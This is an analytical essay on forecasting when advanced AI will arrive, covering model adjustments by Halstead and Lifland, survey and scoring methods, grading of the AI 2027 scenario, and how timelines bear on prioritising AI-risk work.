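Halstead's published figures show where his hazard falls. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

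| Period | Halstead's hazard per year | Hazard in the unadjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | – |
| 2030 to 2034 | 13% | about 20% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 5% | – |

Halstead's hazard declines gradually over two decades. The unadjusted model already includes slower growth in compute and still has a hazard of about 20% in the early 2030s. He lowers this to 13% because he has doubts about the model, including unknown problems and the possibility that AI's poor judgement and alignment will limit its usefulness. He doesn't list a shortage of chips among his reasons.

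Lifland made a similar adjustment in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085 because he thought the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. Much of the tail was already in the model, but his own judgement added 23 years to the 90th percentile.

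By August 2026, Lifland's median was two and a half years earlier than in that forecast, and his 90th percentile was about fifteen years earlier. His 10th percentile was still mid-2027. Most of the change in the median had happened by April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that it had moved to mid-2030. Some of the change in the 90th percentile may be because the August forecasts, unlike the earlier one, exclude deliberate delays.

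### How the AI Futures Model slows progress

METR's original extrapolation extends the trend in time horizons over calendar time. The AI Futures Model instead links each time horizon to an amount of effective compute and calculates how much an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates when effective compute will reach that amount. The forecasters repeat the simulation with different settings to produce a distribution of dates.

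Slower inputs affect only the second step. If the time horizon has to double six more times and each doubling takes four months at the present growth of effective compute, the Automated Coder arrives in two years. If that growth halves after the first year, the last three doublings take eight months each and the Automated Coder arrives in three years.

AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that could slow the growth of inputs to AI development in the near future. Its model also includes two effects that could speed up progress, since AI accelerates the research and each doubling of the time horizon can need less effective compute than the one before. In most simulations, software accounts for most of the progress.

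The simplest alternative is to extrapolate revenue, which shows why a forecaster needs some kind of slowdown. At the end of 2025, annual revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August version of the model can also use revenue to forecast the Automated Coder, but it links revenue to capability rather than to the date, so slower growth in data centres delays revenue too. The forecasters also assume that the leading company's revenue is now growing only five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

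The August forecasts combine three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence about the years after 2030, because he chose the settings for all three himself. All three also use the same assumptions about the growth of compute and research staff, so an error in those assumptions would make all three dates wrong.

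Halstead notes that the forecasters hadn't updated the projected inputs in the eight months since December 2025, and that he had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. The modelled slowdown may therefore start too early.

A shortage of compute can delay later milestones even after AI has automated coding. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months. In others, the feedback loop dies out and superintelligence arrives only after more chips are built. Halstead lengthens the tail of the forecast for the Automated Coder, but he thinks the model exaggerates the waits after it because it leaves out AI that helps to design and build hardware. In his forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he therefore limits the time since the Automated Coder to two, five or ten years or sets no limit, each with a 25% probability. A simulated wait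 of 20 years then becomes just over nine years on average.

### Does a peak in 2027 show an expected slowdown?

In the older model that accompanied *AI 2027*, the forecast for a superhuman coder peaked in 2027 or 2028. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In 2025, Lifland and Peter Johnson, who had examined the model's code, argued online about what caused that peak.

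Johnson complained that the forecast hardly depended on what AI could already do. He gave the model very different starting time horizons and got much the same early dates. Lifland replied that the medians in Johnson's chart differed widely, from 2027 to 2035. The peak did stay at 2027–2028, but he thought this was reasonable because he expected compute and algorithmic progress to slow around 2029, when investment and the number of researchers could no longer keep growing as fast. On this account, arrivals after the slowdown are spread over too many years to form a second peak.

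Johnson attributed the peak to faster-than-exponential growth, which the model gave to 40 to 45% of its simulations. In those simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, n doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However many doublings AI needs, they can never take more than 40 months in total, which is ten times the length of the first doubling. This is why the dates in this group barely moved when Johnson tested starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours, a roughly million-fold range. If an AI that starts at four hours needs 10 more doublings, one that starts at 15 milliseconds needs 30, but the total stays under 40 months in both cases.

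| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes four months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

With ordinary exponential growth, the less capable AI needs almost seven years longer. With the built-in acceleration, it needs one year longer.

Lifland conceded that this behaviour was probably wrong. He would have given rapid acceleration a much lower probability if AI had started from a shorter time horizon, but the model used the same probability for every starting point. He called the implementation crude and suggested instead letting the acceleration begin after any doubling, with some probability each time. He still thought there was a substantial chance that time horizons would accelerate towards infinity, since AI that beats people at tasks of every length would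 have no finite time horizon.

Johnson also objected that the model counted the same evidence twice. METR's trend had recently sped up, and the forecasters took this as evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. But the model separately assumed that AI was already accelerating research, which could explain the faster trend by itself. Lifland thought these were two different effects and saw no reason to leave either out. They agreed on some points in a call, and Lifland planned changes to the model.

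Johnson's test is good evidence about why the peak falls where it does. If a slowdown in 2029 were the main cause, starting with a much less capable AI should push most arrivals into the slow years and flatten the peak. That didn't happen in the accelerating group. Lifland's slowdown could still explain part of the steep fall after the peak, because simulations without the acceleration have to get through the slow years. If built-in acceleration rather than the slowdown produced the peak, reaching the 2030s without an arrival would mainly show that the acceleration was absent, and the curve would be weak evidence about funding.

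The forecasters have since reduced their dependence on this assumption. They now prefer coding uplift to time horizons, partly because people disagree strongly about how much time horizons will accelerate, and the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer. They expect uplift to accelerate too, but that acceleration affects the forecast much less.

### An 80% chance before 2100

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%), not 50%.

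Someone who held both views would have an unconditional median later than 2050, because they would need another 10 percentage points to reach 50%. If the rest of the 80% is spread fairly evenly over the second half of the century, the median is around 2060. The other 20% is this forecast's no-arrival share, which covers worlds where AGI comes after 2100, never comes, or exists but most panellists don't agree that it does.

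The same two numbers also imply a hazard of about 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2050, when the chance reaches 40%, and about 2.2% a year from 2050 to 2100, when it reaches 80%. So, at least on average over such long periods, this hypothetical person expects no burst of progress this decade or slump after it.

Multiplying the medians can mislead because each may come from a different panellist. Suppose three people give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three people's overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 25%. The 40% is a useful summary of the panel's answers, but it may not match any panellist's forecast.

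The panel's late dates also deserve some scepticism. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute itself wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts answered several months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. But some of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates comes from the panel's demanding milestone.

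### How the question shapes the tail

Metaculus questions about AGI have an open upper bound. Forecasters can put probability after the last date on the scale, but they don't specify how it is distributed there. If more than 10% of the combined probability lies beyond the bound, the 90th percentile is known only to be later than that date. Both medians in the first table fall in the next decade, so the bound doesn't affect them, but it hides the difference between a slowdown and a cutoff in the far tail.

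The tools for entering a forecast also favour smooth shapes. Metaculus forecasters have usually drawn their curves with sliders that combine a few bell-shaped pieces, so a single hump with a long tail is easier to enter than a sharp drop at the end of 2030.

The results of surveys of AI researchers depend even more on how the question is asked. In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers. They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined median was 2047. Others, asked when AI could take over every occupation, gave a median of 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view about technology.

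The survey also used two formats. Some researchers named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave their probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates tended to produce later forecasts. Researchers asked for a 90% year had to name one even if they were unsure the milestone would ever arrive, while those asked about fixed dates could give, say, 40% for the last date without accounting for the remaining 60%.

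Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters and a single smooth shape, so it can't represent a sudden drop. Its total probability across all future dates is also 100%, so if a respondent thinks AI may never do every task, the fitted curve assigns the probability of "never" to very late dates.

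The fit can also distort the near future. In the earlier slowdown forecast, compute stops growing after four years and algorithms keep improving at the old rate. Someone who holds this forecast would give probabilities of 62%, 82% and 95% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve with shape 0.66 and scale 17.4 years matches all three to within one percentage point.

| Chance of arrival within | Slowdown forecast | Fitted gamma curve |
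|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 16% |
| 2 years | 13% | 25% |
| 4 years | 39% | 38% |
| 10 years | 62% | 62% |
| 20 years | 82% | 81% |
| 40 years | 95% | 95% |

The fitted curve is highest today and declines from there, without showing the drop in year 4. The respondent's actual curve peaks after 2.6 years. Both curves match the three answers almost exactly, so the answers can't reveal the error. A survey could detect an expected slowdown only by asking about the chance of arrival on both sides of it, such as in 2029 and in 2032.

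## How should a forecast change if the years pass without arrival?

When a year passes without arrival, the forecaster removes that year's probability and rescales the rest until it adds up to 100% again. If F is the cumulative probability on the original curve, the chance of arrival by year T, given no arrival by year t, is

(F(T) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t)).

The same rescaling was an error in the earlier example where all progress ended in year 4, because it threw away cases that were still possible. Here the forecaster knows that the removed cases didn't happen.

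In the base example, the smooth curve has 28% of its probability left after eight years. Half of that, 14%, falls after year 11.9, so the median remaining wait is 3.9 years. If compute growth stops in year 4 and algorithmic progress continues at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, 44% is left after eight years and the median remaining wait is 9.1 years.

| Years without arrival | Median remaining wait, smooth | Median remaining wait, compute stopped in year 4 |
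|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 4 | 3.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 8 | 3.9 years | 9.1 years |
| 12 | 4.4 years | 9.5 years |

On the smooth curve, the remaining wait shrinks at first and then grows, because a long wait is evidence that the milestone is far away. The strength of this evidence depends on the curve for the distance. After eight years, the median remaining wait is only 2.3 years with the gamma curve from the earlier comparison and 11 months with the normal curve, although all three curves started with a median of 5 years.

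Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 shows the size of the effect in a real forecast, although he has since moved to earlier dates. He gave a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029 and a 35% chance of arrival in the following four years. If January 2029 came without arrival, 72% of the original probability would remain, and the median would move from 2030 to the first half of 2033. The median wait would then be a little over four years, about the same as when he drew the curve.

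In his essay for Forethought, Ord predicts that when 2027 passes, some people will dismiss *AI 2027*'s forecasters, because many news outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. But on Kokotajlo's own early-2026 curve, 2027 will probably pass without arrival, and that would rule out only a small part of the forecast's probability.

### Has growth slowed?

A forecaster who only removes the past years and rescales the rest of the curve ignores everything else that happened in those years. Suppose someone was certain that compute growth would stop in year 4. In year 5, AI hasn't arrived and compute is still growing. Rescaling the old curve gives a median remaining wait of 8.8 years. If compute keeps growing, the correct median is 3.6 years, even though developers have scaled up further without success than this forecaster expected.

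The absence of AI is only weak evidence that compute growth has stopped. If a forecaster starts with even odds on the two curves and learns only that eight years have passed without arrival, the chance that compute stopped growing in year 4 rises from 50% to 61%. The forecaster could settle the question by checking chip deliveries.

Finding out whether algorithms still improve after a stop takes more work, but the answer matters even more. Four years after the stop, algorithms would be 40 times as efficient if progress continued at the old rate, and 4.7 times as efficient if it declined with β = 1. Today's measurements are imprecise but could probably distinguish the two. The median remaining wait in year 8 is 9.1 years in the first case and effectively endless in the second, where the formula gives about 18,000 years.

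The stop may also be evidence of how far away the milestone is. In the earlier example, where compute growth stops only if the milestone is more than 8 orders of magnitude away, the median remaining wait in year 8 is almost 16 years instead of 9.1.

Ruling out years that have passed can only move the median date later, and a short period moves it only slightly. If a quarter had a 3% chance of arrival and the probability density near the median is 15% a year, a quarter without arrival moves the median about a month later. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, because new evidence about the pace of progress easily outweighed three months without arrival.

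### Scoring the two shapes

Forecasters can compare curves with a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A good rule is "proper", meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast's density at the actual date. The difference between two forecasts' scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at that date, and the ratio measures how strongly the outcome supports one forecast over the other.

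| AI arrives in year | Density, smooth | Density, compute stops in year 4 | What the date favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% | 13.6% | neither |
| 5 | 10.0% | 4.5% | smooth, 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 3.0% | smooth, 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.3% | slowdown, 2.3 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.14% | 0.58% | slowdown, 4.3 to 1 |

The two curves are identical until year 4, so an arrival before then can't help tell them apart. An arrival just after the stop gives the strongest evidence for the smooth curve, 2.5 to 1, but someone who began with even odds would still give the other curve a 29% chance. If the smooth curve were correct and AI could arrive repeatedly, it would take about 18 independent arrivals on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

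Questions about inputs are much more informative. Between years 4 and 6, the smooth forecaster expects training compute to grow 16-fold, while the slowdown forecaster expects no growth. Suppose the smooth forecaster gives a 95% chance that compute will at least quadruple in that period, and the slowdown forecaster gives 5%. Whether or not it does, the result will favour one forecaster over the other by 19 to 1.

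However, it doesn't show how a stop in compute growth would affect AI progress. Two people can agree that compute will stop growing in 2030 and disagree about what happens afterwards. To compare their views, someone would have to ask them in advance how much time horizons, benchmark scores or algorithmic efficiency will rise in the two years after a stop. Such questions resolve every few months, so each forecaster would build up a record. A long record would be less informative than it looks, because one unusually good generation of models can raise a dozen benchmark scores at once.

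For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The smooth forecaster gives an 81% chance that AI arrives by year 10, and the slowdown forecaster gives 62%. If it arrives by then, the smooth forecaster scores 0.04 and the slowdown forecaster 0.14. If it doesn't, they score 0.65 and 0.39.

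### Eighteen months of forecasts

The closest thing to such a record covers the period since early 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. His formal forecasts date from August 2025, when he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
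|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
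| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July for OpenAI and Anthropic |

In both of his clear misses, he predicted much slower progress than occurred, and most other forecasters predicted even slower progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue only by the end of 2026. Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, and Todd finds that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

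The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. If the proof holds up, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86.

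Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At a steady pace of progress, a score that rises from 2% to 4% can later rise from 10% to 20% in about the same time. He had expected that later rise to end closer to 12%.

His headline claim that almost everyone underestimated progress is too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated the score on a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% forecast, 81% actual).

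Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours the conclusion that progress was fast. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow, but nobody could yet say it was too fast. Todd's own revenue forecast may still prove too fast.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, for each quantity it predicted. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall estimate was about 0.65 in February 2026 and closer to 0.75 by July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

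Individual results differed widely from the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the February grading, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with the scenario's prediction of $38 billion for the largest company. But the best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from a starting point of 72% but well short of the scenario's prediction of 85%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

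The grade depends on choices the graders made. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve published with the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February result from about 0.65 to 0.75. For the August grading, the team dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which may explain some of the improvement since February.

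Later evidence on the scenario is mixed. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled as a sign that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI can do is more than 100 times too high.

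The forecasters convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time spans by the pace. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months away. At a pace of 0.65, that becomes 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which leads to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the year to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for the slowdown in inputs that they expect, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

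That adjustment comes from their model. Neither the grading nor Todd's scoring tests what happens after growth stops, because compute grew quickly throughout the months they cover.

Both exercises do bear on how much probability is left for the years after a stop. In the base example, if total progress before a stop in year 4 is 1.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of one, the chance of arrival before the stop rises from 39% to 52%. Anyone who had hedged between the slow and fast trends, as Todd did, should therefore move some probability from the late years to the early ones. But most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so fast progress on benchmarks may overstate how quickly it is getting closer.

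### The case for working on the early years

In the slowdown version of the base example, the four years before the stop average 10% of the probability each, and the ten years after it have 3% each. The later years together still have a third of the probability, so this difference alone isn't a reason to ignore them. The case for concentrating on the early years also depends on the claim that work achieves more if AI arrives soon.

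A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought makes that claim. The commenter argues that if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks, the risks will be greater, and people working on them today can aim at companies and methods that already exist. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival is more often useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival is if AI comes early. The same comment gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

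The blog Multiplier uses the example of a master's degree in public policy to show how much depends on this claim. The student gives up work in 2027 and 2028 and is then 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, after which the degree makes no difference. The post uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt to weight each period by how much of the important decision-making about AI will happen in it.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
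|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage weights, the degree gains 18% (40% of 45%) and loses 15%, so it is worth taking. With them, it gains 17% and loses 44%. The two options tie if work before 2029 is just 1.2 times as valuable as later work. The post uses a factor of three, adapted from a survey on a slightly different question, and says that its weights may be totally wrong.

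The share of decisions between 2029 and 2036 affects the first comparison, but the far tail does not, because the degree no longer helps by 2037. If an expected slowdown moved enough decisions past 2036 to cut that share from 45% to below 37.5%, the degree would be the worse option even without extra weight on the early years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, disputes that early work always has the most leverage. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets the people working on AI risk build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it 2.1 to 6 times as large.

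The note also estimates that, if humans keep control of AI, the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. At the upper estimate, someone who could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to reduce it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. The note finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once, but less plausible for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups that use AI, it favours worlds where AI is more than ten years away.

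### The case for slow work

Ord accepts that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival. He thinks people already working on AI risk may have focused too much on it and neglected projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

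The 80% includes every case in which AI doesn't arrive too early, even those in which it arrives so late that the book no longer matters. If the book's influence on AI lasted only until Ord's median, 12 years away, the book would help in 30% of cases.

The shape of the forecast greatly affects this calculation. In the table, a project takes five years to complete and then helps if AI arrives in the following twenty years.

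| Forecast | AI arrives too early | Project helps | AI arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Compute stops in year 4, algorithms continue at 0.4 | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| Compute stops in year 4, algorithms decline with β = 1 | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Everything stops in year 4 | 39% | 0% | 61% |

A larger tail doesn't by itself make slow work more valuable, because Ord's argument depends on the probability that AI arrives in the decade or two after the work is finished. Very late dates add little. The chance that AI comes too early hardly differs between the four forecasts, but the chance that the project helps falls from 48% to zero. A commenter on the Forethought essay pointed out that the AI Futures Project's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 with Kokotajlo's settings. Few projects started now would still matter in 2195.

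*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes that people start slow research programmes even if they have no time to finish them, because AIs could later take over the work. An unfinished programme would at least give those AIs a direction chosen by people. This argument doesn't depend on a late arrival, so it would work on any of the four curves, provided that AI can do useful research before it becomes dangerous.

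Another commenter on Ord's essay objected that people working on AI risk aren't well prepared for early arrival either, because they do too much research on problems that can't be solved in a few years and too little to gain more time, for example by campaigning for a pause. The case for trying to gain time is strongest for someone who puts a lot of probability on the next few years. A successful campaign would also change the curve by shifting probability from those years to later ones, when slow projects would have had time to produce results.

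Ord's advice to avoid plans tailored to the present world, by contrast, depends directly on the chance of a late arrival. If AI comes in 2035, he expects that the leading companies may have changed, perhaps after a bubble burst, and that China may have caught up in chips. He therefore advises against giving up one's values to please those now in power, and against making statements that would look foolish if AI took another decade. This advice is worth following even if the probability of arrival in the 2030s is only moderate, because it does little harm if AI arrives early.

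Planners can also delay some slow projects until they see whether compute growth stops. In the base example, a five-year project that begins in year 4 has a 38% chance of finishing before AI arrives if growth continues, and 67% if compute has just stopped growing and algorithms keep improving at the old rate. But a research field founded in year 4 is four years behind one founded today, and some work for late arrival has to begin early, as Forethought points out.
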